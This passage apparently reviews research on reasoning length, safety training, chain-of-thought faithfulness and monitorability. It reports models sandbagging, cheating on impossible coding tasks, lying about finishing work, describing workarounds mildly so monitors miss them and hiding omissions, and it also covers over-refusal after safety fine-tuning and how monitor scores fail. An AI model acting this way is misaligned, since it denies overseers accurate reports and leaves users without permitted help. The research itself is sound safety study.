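Short and template reasoning worked about as well as the improved long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote both kinds of long reasoning, yet they had very different effects, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Some reasoning still helped, since fixed refusals worked well on only one of the four models.

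Much of the trouble with the default examples came from what Zhang and colleagues call weak vacillation, in which the reasoning rejects the harmful core of a request but hesitates over harmless-looking details around it. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing examples with other risky patterns did not help, but when the researchers also removed those with weak vacillation, the rate of harmful answers fell from 45% to 21%. Hesitation probably makes reasoning longer as well as less safe, so it could help explain why unsafe responses are longer even if length itself does no harm.

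Different models wrote the short and long examples, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short examples instead of GPT-4o, the same Qwen model's rate of harmful answers rose from 7.3% to 14.7%. Short and improved long reasoning differed by only 0.6 percentage points on that model.

Huang and colleagues also tried to restore the safety of s1.1-32B by training it on 1,000 safety examples. Examples with short, fixed reasoning and a direct refusal cut its harmful score from 60.4% to 0.8%, while long examples from the SafeChain dataset cut it to 30.8%. But the short examples lowered average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, while the long ones lowered it only to 56.3%. Training a model to refuse in one fixed way may also teach it to reason less on other tasks.

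### Length and risk across models

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, looked for a relationship between length and risk in 19 reasoning models, using 1,128 harmful requests. Their measure of response complexity is

√(T × t̄),

where T is the number of tokens in the response and t̄ is the average number of tokens per sentence. Doubling the length of the response has the same effect on this measure as doubling the length of its sentences.

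Models with more complex responses tended to give less risky answers (rank correlation −0.53) and to have a smaller share of harmful text in their chains of thought (−0.59). Gao and colleagues call both associations weak. Because the models differ in many ways, these correlations cannot show that longer reasoning makes a given model safer, but they are evidence against the idea that long reasoning is generally dangerous. Answer risk was much more closely related to recognizing the user's intent, with a correlation of −0.95.

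The same study compared the Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using the same weights. Thinking made the smallest model and the largest, which has 235 billion parameters, riskier, but it made mid-sized models safer. Gao and colleagues attribute the largest model's increased risk to an excessive tendency to help.

In another test of the Qwen3 models, *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found instead that Qwen3-8B was less safe with thinking on. Its safety score on questions about deception fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the effect of thinking may depend on the test as well as the model. The form of refusals changes little on average. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the frequency of features such as apologies and appeals to ethics differed by an average of only 2 percentage points between standard and reasoning versions of four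 models.

### When harmful intent is hard to notice

Longer thinking has a clearer benefit when a model has to work out that a request is harmful. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested models on prompts with harmful intent spread through long contexts. With the same weights, gpt-oss-120b responded safely 27.0% of the time at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high.

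The benefit was largest in long contexts. With 64,000 tokens of context, the share of safe responses rose from 12% at low effort to 63% at high effort. Without the extra text, it rose from 72% to 92%, and was already 91% at medium effort. When the prompts stated the same harmful aims openly, the model gave safe responses at least 98% of the time at its standard setting, so more thinking could have added little.

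The smaller gpt-oss-20b provides some evidence about the cause. The table shows its results with 16,000 tokens of context.

| Effort | Average reasoning length | Safe responses | Failed to recognize harm | Gave a warning but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

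Most of the improvement came from recognizing harm more often. Fu and colleagues caution that the result may not be due to length alone, because effort may also affect the model's style, its self-correction and its use of safety policies. They also counted a response as unsafe only if it fully achieved the harmful aim, so some "safe" responses may have given partial help.

Results for gpt-oss may not apply to other models. On the questions about being shut down, for example, more thinking shifted the answers of Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 in opposite directions.

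### Reinforcement learning with a safety reward

Developers can also use RL to reward safety itself. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for a response that is safe and does not refuse needlessly, and 0 for any other. Without the condition about needless refusals, a model could earn the full reward by refusing everything.

*Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* combined a safety reward from Llama-Guard with L1's penalty for missing a requested length. The researchers trained L1-Exact for 300 steps on prompts from SafeChain, each with a random requested length of up to 4,000 tokens. They then tested the model at requested lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. The retrained model was safer than the original L1, and its safety improved as the requested length increased.

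The requested lengths were random, so a large number did not signal a dangerous prompt, which strengthens the case that length mattered. But the test had only 60 harmful prompts with one response each, so each response changed the score by 1.7 percentage points. Llama-Guard also graded both the training and the test responses, and the model may have learned to pass this classifier in particular. The shortest requested length was 512 tokens, so the result does not conflict with ZeroThink's success when the model did no thinking.

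Jia and colleagues compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts from STAR-1, a safety dataset. The RL reward came from a model trained on preferences between responses. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 and average scores on two safety tests, AttaQ and AIR-Bench, where higher scores are safer.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
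| With supervised fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
| With RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
| With RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

RL did better on both safety tests without lowering accuracy, but on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, supervised fine-tuning also produced most of the improvement. AIR-Bench measures how often models refuse, so a model that refused too much would still score high. Excessive refusal is a real risk with the STAR-1 dataset. Fu and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 36.4% of harmless requests after fine-tuning on it, compared with 1.6% before.

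Jia and colleagues also tested whether training had changed the model's next-token predictions on the same text. They gave the original and trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reasoning written by the original model and measured entropy at words such as "wait" and "but". Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one token and higher when it spreads probability over several. On harmful prompts, average entropy was 0.24 for the original, 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.09 after RL.

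The models were given the same text, so differences in length cannot explain these results. Both kinds of training changed what the models were likely to write next. Lower entropy does not necessarily make a model safer, though, because a low-entropy model could be very likely to comply or very likely to refuse.

### What each comparison holds fixed

The findings are easier to reconcile when we separate changes to the thinking of one model from changes to its training.

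| Comparison | Held fixed | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 models in four thinking modes | Weights, requests | Amount of thinking, inserted text | Safer with none and with much more |
| gpt-oss-120b at three effort levels | Weights, requests | Effort instruction, length | Safer at higher effort |
| Retrained L1 at four requested lengths | Weights, requests | Requested length | Safer with longer requests |
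| s1.1-32B and its starting model | Requests | Supervised reasoning training, length | Less safe after training |
| Short and improved long safety examples | Starting models, number of examples | Length, author and content of the examples | About equally safe |
| RL and supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 | Starting models, training prompts | Training method, possibly length | Somewhat safer with RL |

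The first three comparisons show that changing how a trained model thinks can make it considerably safer or less safe. A plausible explanation is that a model can refuse an openly harmful request almost at once, and further reasoning gives it chances to abandon the refusal, but it needs some reasoning to detect hidden harm. MoreThink's success on openly harmful requests suggests that enough additional reasoning can also correct early mistakes.

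The other three comparisons show that training also matters. Short and long safety examples gave similar results, so length probably does not explain most of training's effect. None of the three comparisons isolates RL on ordinary reasoning tasks at equal length. Comparing checkpoints from one RL run at matched lengths would do that. Ideally, the comparison would separate results for open and hidden requests, because longer reasoning could make a model less safe on one kind and safer on the other.

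## Whether shorter reasoning is more or less faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it states what influenced the answer. Length penalties don't reward a model for stating these influences, so they could make reasoning less faithful. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons chains of thought may become harder to monitor. But long reasoning gives a model room to argue plausibly for an answer it chose for other reasons, and a length penalty could remove that argument. Two studies tested whether shorter reasoning is more or less faithful and reached opposite conclusions.

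### The hint test

Researchers usually cannot see what caused a model's answer, so they plant a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, often from MMLU, and record the answer. Then they ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". If the model chose B the first time and D the second, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges this. The faithfulness rate is

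faithful switches / all switches to the hinted answer.

If a model switches its answer on 1,000 questions and discloses the hint's influence on 400 of them, its disclosure rate is 40%. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, DeepSeek-R1's rate was about 60% when the hint was a professor's opinion.

The rate leaves out every question on which the model kept its original answer, so it can rise even if the model doesn't disclose the hint more often. Suppose that training taught this model to resist the hint on 300 of the 600 questions where it had silently followed the hint. The rate would rise from 40% to 57%, though the model would still disclose the hint on the same 400 questions. A model that can't decide between B and D may also switch to the hinted answer by chance, and it is then counted as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint.

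Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran this test with several kinds of hint and found that shorter chains of thought tended to be more faithful. This is a correlation among responses whose lengths varied naturally, so the content of the reasoning may have determined its length. A model that follows a hint without mentioning it has to justify its answer some other way, which can take much more text than writing "The professor says D, so I'll go with D."

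The correlation is only weak evidence that a length penalty would increase faithfulness. Developers usually apply length penalties on mathematics problems, which contain no hints. Rewarding short solutions to those problems may not affect what a model discloses about a hint such as a professor's opinion.

### A fall in faithfulness, measured by keywords

Arora and Zanette ran a hint test on the models they had trained with different penalty strengths. Their software counted a response as faithful if it contained words such as "Stanford" and "professor". By this measure, faithfulness fell as the penalty increased.

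Their penalty shortened responses to questions unlike the mathematics problems in the training data. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 623 tokens after training without a penalty and 415 after training with the strongest one. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the averages were 671 and 273. The penalty probably shortened responses to hinted MMLU questions too.

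A short response is less likely to pass a keyword search. Suppose every 100 tokens of reasoning have a 10% chance of including the word "professor", whether or not the model uses the hint. A 1,000-token chain would then contain the word 65% of the time, and a 300-token chain 27%. Measured faithfulness would fall by more than half, even though the chance of a mention per token was the same.

A strong length penalty can also move content from the chain of thought into the visible answer. Arora and Zanette published two responses to a question about changing $300 into pounds and euros. With a penalty of α = 0.2, the chain of thought contained the whole calculation. With α = 0.4, it contained only a three-step plan with no converted amounts, and the model did the arithmetic in its visible answer. The full response still included the calculation, but a test that examines only the chain of thought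 would count it as missing.

### A second study with the opposite result

Luc Feron and a co-author revisited the question in *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. They did the work during a two-week sprint in MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers.

They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics, using a variant of GRPO and Arora and Zanette's penalty for long correct answers. For Qwen3-4B, they used 2,400 problems from the earlier study's data, with eight rollouts per problem, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They trained at several penalty strengths, including zero. For the third model, they used the versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that Arora and Zanette had already trained.

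Their most compressed version of Qwen3-4B used only about 15% as many tokens as the original. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 appeared to hold up in the runs they checked, but they gave each version just one attempt at each of the 30 problems. One lucky or unlucky answer therefore changed the score by 3.3 percentage points, so a modest decline could easily go unnoticed, though a collapse would be visible.

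The hint test used 5,000 MMLU questions and several types of hint borrowed from Anthropic. Another language model, GPT-5.1-mini, judged whether the chain of thought presented the answer as depending on the hint. By this measure, faithfulness rose in all three models as the penalty increased. In the two models the researchers trained themselves, it also rose with the number of training steps.

The comparison between penalty strengths is the better evidence about the penalty, since each additional training step can change much besides length.

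The researchers also plotted faithfulness against how much each version's median chain of thought had shrunk on MATH-500, and found a roughly linear relationship. They measured length and faithfulness on different tests, so the relationship can't come from how hinted questions affect length. But many of the points are checkpoints from the same few training runs, so they aren't independent, and the evidence for the relationship is weaker than it looks.

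Faithfulness also cannot keep rising as the reasoning gets shorter, because an empty chain of thought discloses nothing and would score zero by this measure. The researchers found it difficult to shorten the reasoning further without damaging the models, and did not reach the point where faithfulness begins to fall.

### How scoring and hint placement changed the result

The two studies agree about R1-Distill-Qwen-7B more than their conclusions suggest, because they counted different things. A chain of thought might mention the professor's opinion, say that the model must reason independently, and then settle on the professor's answer. A keyword search counts this response as faithful because it contains the word "professor", while the judge counts it as unfaithful because the reasoning denies that the hint mattered.

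Invented figures for 100 switched answers show how a penalty could lower one measure while raising the other.

| Chain of thought | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Does not mention the hint | 20 | 40 |
| Mentions the hint but does not rely on it | 50 | 15 |
| Gives the hint as a reason | 30 | 45 |
| **Faithful by keywords** | 80% | 60% |
| **Faithful by the judge's standard** | 30% | 45% |

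In this example, the penalty mostly removes responses in which the model mentions the hint but denies using it. In some of these cases the model stops mentioning the hint, and in others it admits using it. Both measures are accurate, and which one matters depends on what the reader needs to know. The penalty helps a reader who wants to know why the model chose D, but not one who only needs a sign that a hint was present, because twice as many responses now never mention it.

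*side effects of length penalty in rl* tested whether scoring explained the disagreement by rescoring Arora and Zanette's own models. By the judge's standard, faithfulness rose with the penalty for every type of hint. The researchers then tried to reproduce the original figures using the keyword-style measure. Their results fell within the 95% confidence interval for all but one of the models, so the earlier finding holds under that measure.

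Reproducing Arora and Zanette's result required trying the hint in different positions. Faithfulness rates differed considerably depending on whether the hint was at the start, middle or end of the prompt. Position explained more of the gap between the replication's first figures and Arora and Zanette's than the choice of a keyword search or a language model to detect mentions of the hint. The replication's main results use a hint in the middle, partly because other studies usually put it there and partly because that position made the models switch answers most often.

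The scoring method thus explains the change in direction, and the hint's placement explains much of the difference in level. A single faithfulness rate is hard to interpret because it applies to one kind of hint, in one position, under one definition of faithfulness. Comparing two models' rates is useful only if all three are the same.

The judge's standard is closer to the meaning of faithfulness, but it depends on another model's interpretation. A short chain such as "the professor says D, so D" is easy to classify. In a long one, the model may cite the hint, doubt it, work through the problem and return to the hint at the end, and a judge could reasonably call that faithful or unfaithful. If judges tend to call such cases unfaithful, part of the measured improvement could come from shorter chains being easier to classify. Comparing the judge's labels with human labels, separately for short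 and long chains, would show how large this effect is.

### How much of the increase comes from length

The simplest explanation for the increase is that the original model was already more faithful when it wrote less, and the penalty only made short chains more common. The researchers estimated how much of the increase this explains in Qwen3-4B by combining the original model's faithfulness rate at each length with the penalized model's mix of lengths.

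For the model trained with the strongest penalty, this left about 59% of the increase in faithfulness unexplained. At a given length, models trained with stronger penalties were also more faithful than those trained with weaker ones. The penalty therefore did more than make the original model's short responses more common.

The researchers say they have ruled out length as the full explanation for the increase, but have not shown that length explains any of it. They therefore warn against concluding that length caused the other 41%.

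Their caution is justified because the calculation combines results from different questions. When the original model has no idea of the answer, it may write a short chain and say that it is relying on the professor. Making it write less on other questions might then not change how faithful its reasoning is.

The 59% is also uncertain. It averages over all switched responses, so types of hint that cause more switches count for more. If training changed which hints the model followed, the mix of hints in each length group would change too, and the calculation would attribute the result to something other than length. The original model probably wrote few chains as short as the penalized model's, so its rates at those lengths would be based on few examples. The share also depends on whether the calculation applies the new lengths or the new rates first.

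A better estimate would compare responses to the same question with the same hint. Anyone could attempt this because the researchers have published the responses that switched to the hinted answer, those that did not, and the judge's verdicts. The data would also show whether the penalized models switched less often, which could raise the faithfulness rate without any more disclosure.

Every version of Qwen3-4B was most faithful when its reasoning fell within about the same range of lengths, and less faithful when its reasoning was shorter or longer. A length penalty that pushed most responses below that range might make the model less faithful, even if a milder penalty had made it more faithful.

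### A follow-up question and the missing mechanism

A model can fail to mention a hint without lying about it, so the researchers also showed each model its own reasoning and asked whether the hint had been a significant input into its choice. They also asked the question in reverse, so that "yes" meant the model had not relied on the hint. A model earned one point for admitting the hint's influence both times and half a point for admitting it once. One that answered "yes" to both questions would get half a point, so a model could not score high just by agreeing.

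When the original chain of thought had mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely than the original model to admit using it. This could have been because the two models were reading different reasoning, so the researchers gave the penalized model the original model's chains of thought. It still admitted using the hint more often than the original model did.

This is the clearest evidence that the training changed more than length, because both models read the same text. It does not show that the penalized model's own reasoning is more faithful, since a model that admits something when asked may not volunteer it. But the change is in the same direction as the main result, and neither a keyword search nor the length of the text being read can explain it.

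It is unknown why training on short mathematics solutions has this effect. The researchers first looked for a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to faithfulness, which the penalty might have strengthened by accident. The direction they found separated faithful responses from unfaithful ones. Adding it to the model's activations made responses more faithful, but subtracting it did not make them less faithful. The researchers suspect it represented putting the hint into words rather than faithfulness in general, and they abandoned this explanation.

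They also measured backtracking by how often the word "wait" appeared per token. Among correct solutions to the same mathematics problem, the longest usually had a higher rate than the shortest, so the penalty discouraged backtracking, and the rate fell during training. The fall in this rate is more informative than the raw counts in Arora and Zanette's study, where the average number of backtracks on MATH-500 dropped from 19.14 to 6.39 as responses became shorter.

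On the hint test, by contrast, among responses that followed the hint, the models trained with and without a penalty backtracked at about the same overall rate, though the penalized model backtracked more often in short responses. In a model trained without a penalty, responses to the professor hint that backtracked more were more faithful than others of the same length.

After reading the responses, the researchers suggest that a model sometimes goes back and forth between its own answer and the hinted one until it can only resolve the conflict by citing the hint. A penalty might make this happen sooner. They offer this as speculation, and the backtracking results do not settle it. Without a known mechanism, there is little basis for predicting whether the effect would appear in larger models or with another kind of penalty. All the models in both studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer,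 which makes them far smaller than the models developers most need to monitor.

### Refusals, shortcuts and missing code

*side effects of length penalty in rl* also tested the models on 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception. A judge sorted each response into full compliance, compliance with caveats, a refusal with an explanation, or a terse refusal. Terse refusals were more common in all three models after training with a strong penalty than after training without one. The error estimates imply increases of about 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 3 for Nemotron-Nano-8B. Explained refusals became rarer, and overall compliance changed only slightly, rising in some models and falling in others.

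Although these models had learned to reason much less, they did not become consistently more willing to help with fraud. They mainly changed how they refused, which is slightly worse for users, who may no longer learn what was wrong with a request. However, the researchers treated each trained model as fixed when estimating significance, and a second training run with the same penalty might give a somewhat different increase.

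The penalty hardly changed how Qwen3-4B behaved in ordinary conversation. The judge compared answers to 100 real user messages from versions of the model trained with and without the penalty. Both versions showed very similar levels of confident falsehood, confusion and rudeness, and their answers were about equally informative. A comparison of only 100 messages could have missed small or rare problems.

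The penalty had clearer effects on tedious work. In one test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one error, "independant". The original model was right in 94% of 100 attempts, usually by going through the text word by word. After 100 steps of training with a strong penalty, it was right in 84%. In half of its failures, it considered the text one paragraph at a time and concluded there were no mistakes.

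The model chose this shortcut at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected how it planned the task as well as when it stopped. It went back to checking every word when the prompt told it to work step by step, so it had not lost the skill. The drop is 2.3 standard deviations, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence for a single task. The baseline is the model before any reinforcement learning, so some of the drop could come from the training rather than the penalty.

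In a programming test, the models had to turn one method of a class into a separate function and return the complete revised code. The researchers gave their most compressed version of Qwen3-4B 50 attempts at each task, and its accuracy fell sharply on two tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped where the old method had been and left out the rest.

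In those two tasks, none of the missing code needed editing. When the researchers reordered the methods so that a later one needed a change, performance recovered completely. They conclude that the model still did the essential work and skipped only the copying. This is a generous reading, since the instructions asked for the full code and a class with missing methods would break any program that uses them. But the recovery shows that the model was not simply stopping at a fixed length.

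The researchers then asked a judge to predict the omissions from the chains of thought. It could not, because the reasoning never mentioned a decision to leave anything out. So the same kind of training that made models more open about a professor's hint also produced a shortcut that they did not disclose. The hint test measures only whether a model acknowledges a cue in its prompt, so a higher score does not mean that the model will report its own decisions.

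## Monitorability during large training runs

The two studies of faithfulness under length penalties used only small models. For much larger models, the main evidence comes from OpenAI, which measured monitorability during two of its own training runs. Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's output can predict a given property of its behavior, such as whether it cheated. It requires less than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can leave out much of what produced an answer and still reveal the cheating.

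### How OpenAI scores monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, describes 13 evaluations. In each, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The monitor is usually GPT-5 Thinking at high effort. It may see the chain of thought, the actions and final answer, or everything.

In intervention tests, researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the change influenced the answer. The hint test is one example, and a more realistic one adds a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case. In process tests, they use problems that have only a few known solutions and check whether the reasoning follows one of them. For a physics question about the speed of a muon, experts listed three valid routes to the answer. Outcome-property tests concern behavior that researchers can establish without reading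 the reasoning. If a coding task is impossible and the model still passes all of the task's tests, it must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating.

The score is

true positive rate × true negative rate.

Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 attempts. The monitor flags 16 of those 20, so its true positive rate is 0.8. It also wrongly flags 8 of the 80 honest attempts, so its true negative rate is 0.9. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that guessed at random would score 0.25, and one that flagged everything would score 0.

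The score is suitable for comparing checkpoints because it does not depend directly on how often the model cheats. If a later checkpoint cheated in 50 of 100 attempts and both rates stayed the same, the score would still be 0.72. The share of flags that were correct would rise from 67% to 89%, even though the monitor was no better at distinguishing attempts with cheating from those without.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint caused. If a model chooses D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it, the hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the D answers. The adjustment therefore gives a monitor a true positive rate of 1 if it attributes at least 71% of those answers to the hint.

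### The o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max runs

The researchers applied these tests to checkpoints from early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a coding model. Average monitorability rose considerably at the start of both runs and then largely held steady, except for a considerable fall in the middle of the Codex Max run. It mostly rose and fell with the number of thinking tokens.

OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale of these runs does not materially reduce monitorability. Its research summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), cautions that the results are "only two datapoints" and that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

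The averages also hide some declines. During the o3 run, scores fell notably on three of the simpler intervention tests. Two were hint tests based on GPQA and DAFT, another multiple-choice dataset. The model's reasoning on these tests became shorter during training, which the researchers consider the likely reason for the lower scores.

The third test concerned sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). The test included a warning that the model would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of dangerous subjects, along with an incorrect answer it could use. As o3's score fell, the average effect of this warning on its answers also fell, almost to zero, so there was hardly any sandbagging left to detect.

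If the warning stops having an effect, the score can fall even when the monitor is right. Suppose the warning has no effect on a question that the model gets wrong 20% of the time. In ten attempts with the warning and ten without, the model might by chance make three mistakes with the warning and one without. The calculation would attribute at least two-thirds of the three mistakes to the warning, and a monitor that correctly found no sandbagging would get a true positive rate of 0. Questions where the model happened to make more mistakes without the warning would not offset this, because the calculation includes only questions where the warning appears to increase mistakes.

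The researchers recognized that their score did not handle such cases properly. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released many of the tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a new filter that makes the estimates more robust to noise. The fall on the sandbagging test is therefore poor evidence that o3 learned to hide anything, while the falls on the two hint tests are more likely to be real.

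### Changing effort in a finished model

The same tests show a similar pattern when only the effort setting changes. Across OpenAI's models, higher effort generally produced longer chains of thought and higher monitorability. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the actions and final answer.

Monitorability scores depend on more than the length of the reasoning. On the tests without tools, o3-mini best combined short reasoning with high monitorability, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest of the models tested. However, the monitors were OpenAI models, which may read the reasoning of related models more easily.

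In a further experiment, the researchers asked the model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. Monitorability improved, especially for models that had originally reasoned at low effort. The original answer was already fixed, so better behavior cannot explain the improvement. But the questions were directly about the property being tested, so the extra text was far more relevant than ordinary reasoning of the same length would be. Monitorability improved less when the monitor saw only the model's answers to the follow-up questions, without the reasoning.

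### Why the agreement does not measure the effect of length

Reasoning length and monitorability moved together both during training and when researchers changed the effort setting. The effort-setting result makes it more plausible that length contributed to the changes in monitorability during training, but it does not show how much, because neither training run held length fixed. Early training could have taught the models to work through problems more explicitly, which would make their reasoning both longer and more informative. The checkpoints within each run are also not independent of one another.

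The effort results could give a rough estimate of how much of a fall in monitorability during training is due to shorter reasoning. Suppose that halving a finished model's reasoning length lowers its score from 0.80 to 0.75. If the score fell from 0.80 to 0.70 during training as the reasoning length halved, length would explain about half of the fall. This assumes that a mid-training checkpoint responds to length as the finished model does, which is doubtful. Training copies with and without length pressure, as in the grid described earlier, would test the assumption directly.

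Difficulty is another possible cause. As a model improves, a question that once took several steps of written work may need almost none. The model might then write less and give less evidence of what influenced its answer, so monitorability would fall along with length, even if adding more words would not restore it. Some misbehavior also needs little reasoning. In the impossible tasks, for example, a model whose tools fail can lie about having finished, and the researchers found cases of this that the monitor could not have detected from the chain of thought.

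Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found the opposite pattern in two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Using the same type of score, they found lower monitorability on harder tasks. They suggest that a model facing a problem beyond its ability may use a hint without saying so. Monitorability could therefore be low both on easy questions, which need no written reasoning, and on hard ones, which the model cannot reason through.

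Xiong and colleagues also saw early gains followed by much smaller ones, but the pattern depended on the training data. Training on mathematics raised the average score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, and the best score over the next 500 steps was 0.04 lower. Training models to follow precise instructions gave larger early gains, while training the 4-billion-parameter model on science made it less monitorable on programming and sandbagging tests. Their method exaggerates the contrast between early and late training because they calculated the early gain from the best score in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to exceed the starting score even if monitorability hasn't changed.

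The same study varied the cap on response length during training. After 400 steps on mathematics problems, the smaller model's monitorability score was 0.36 with a cap of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, although its accuracy was slightly better with the longer caps. This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues think the longer caps encouraged diffuse or redundant reasoning.

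The monitor may also explain some of the difference. Xiong and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is much weaker than GPT-5 Thinking and may have had more trouble finding the relevant sentence in a long chain of thought. A training cap can also change a model's learned behavior, while an effort setting leaves its weights unchanged. The result resembles the finding that length penalties made small models more likely to acknowledge hints, and it too may not apply to large models.

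### Why more training could reverse the trend

Ordinary outcome-based training doesn't directly reward a model for hiding information in its chain of thought, and mentioning a relevant fact may help it reach a correct answer. But OpenAI's researchers give several reasons why monitorability could fall in larger runs.

A length limit is the clearest example of a training pressure that could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Ordinary language is not the most compact way to record a calculation, so a model under pressure to save tokens could drift toward a private shorthand. It could also leave out details that a monitor needs but that earn no reward. This could happen even without an explicit length penalty, because the maximum response length already limits how much the model can write.

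Rewards for the final answer can also affect the reasoning indirectly. If training discourages a certain kind of answer, the model may become less likely to make similar statements in its chain of thought, because the same weights produce both. Random variation in the weight updates could gradually change the language of the reasoning, even if no reward favors the change.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper from before these experiments, argues that the more outcome-based reinforcement learning a model receives, the further its reasoning could move from ordinary language. In older training methods, people wrote or judged nearly all the data, which kept a model's text readable. Outcome-based reinforcement learning lacks this constraint. The o3 and Codex Max runs are evidence that models' reasoning had not yet moved away from ordinary language to an important degree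 in late 2025.

### GPT-6 Astra and later evidence

In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. It added three newer tests to the 2025 set and used a stronger monitor and the new noise filter. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with those for o3 and Codex Max, but OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way.

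Most of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omitted or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed. More of Astra's chains of thought than Sol's were empty or nearly empty. At medium effort, Astra reasoned for much less time than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

When the two models' chains of thought were equally long, and long enough, the gap largely closed on three tests, which covered hidden sabotage, impossible coding tasks and the effect of adding missing evidence to a medical case. The gap remained on tests of destructive actions and of whether a patient's opinion had influenced a diagnosis, where GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification for its answer.

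On impossible coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also differed in monitorability when their chains of thought were short and equally long. OpenAI attributes this mostly to how the monitor distinguished cheating from honest work, and partly to Astra's milder wording. Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint.

Most of the aggregate difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore seems to come from their different mixes of reasoning lengths, though on some tests a smaller difference remains at equal length. The equal-length comparison is imperfect because each measurement comes from one effort setting, and GPT-6 Astra writes less at a given setting. It may therefore compare GPT-6 Astra at high effort with GPT-5.6 Sol at medium.

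Some of the information missing from GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought appeared elsewhere in its output. On the patient-opinion test, its final answers acknowledged the patient's view more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, even though its chains of thought disclosed less. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on average with GPT-6 Astra. But one of these gains arose because GPT-6 Astra hid confidential figures more clumsily, putting them in conspicuous places. A monitor that saw everything, including the chains of thought, still did worse with GPT-6 Astra at most output lengths.

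These results cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the two models differ in other ways. GPT-6 Astra may write less reasoning partly because it needs less. With reasoning switched off, it can complete many more tasks than earlier models, including some that require an immediate numerical answer and so leave no room to reason elsewhere in the output.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning that the model predicts text better. Changes made before reinforcement learning begins could therefore reduce monitorability. The study links reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models to a different problem, greater control over the chain of thought. A model with more control can, for example, follow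 an instruction to avoid certain words in its reasoning. In GPT-6 Astra, unlike earlier models, this control increased especially during reinforcement learning. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report similar concerns from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

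Further training may recover some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a model whose chain of thought had become less monitorable after training compressed it. Bakker and Anwar added a training stage that rewarded chains of thought for being informative about the model's output, and monitorability improved. The reward did not come from a monitor.
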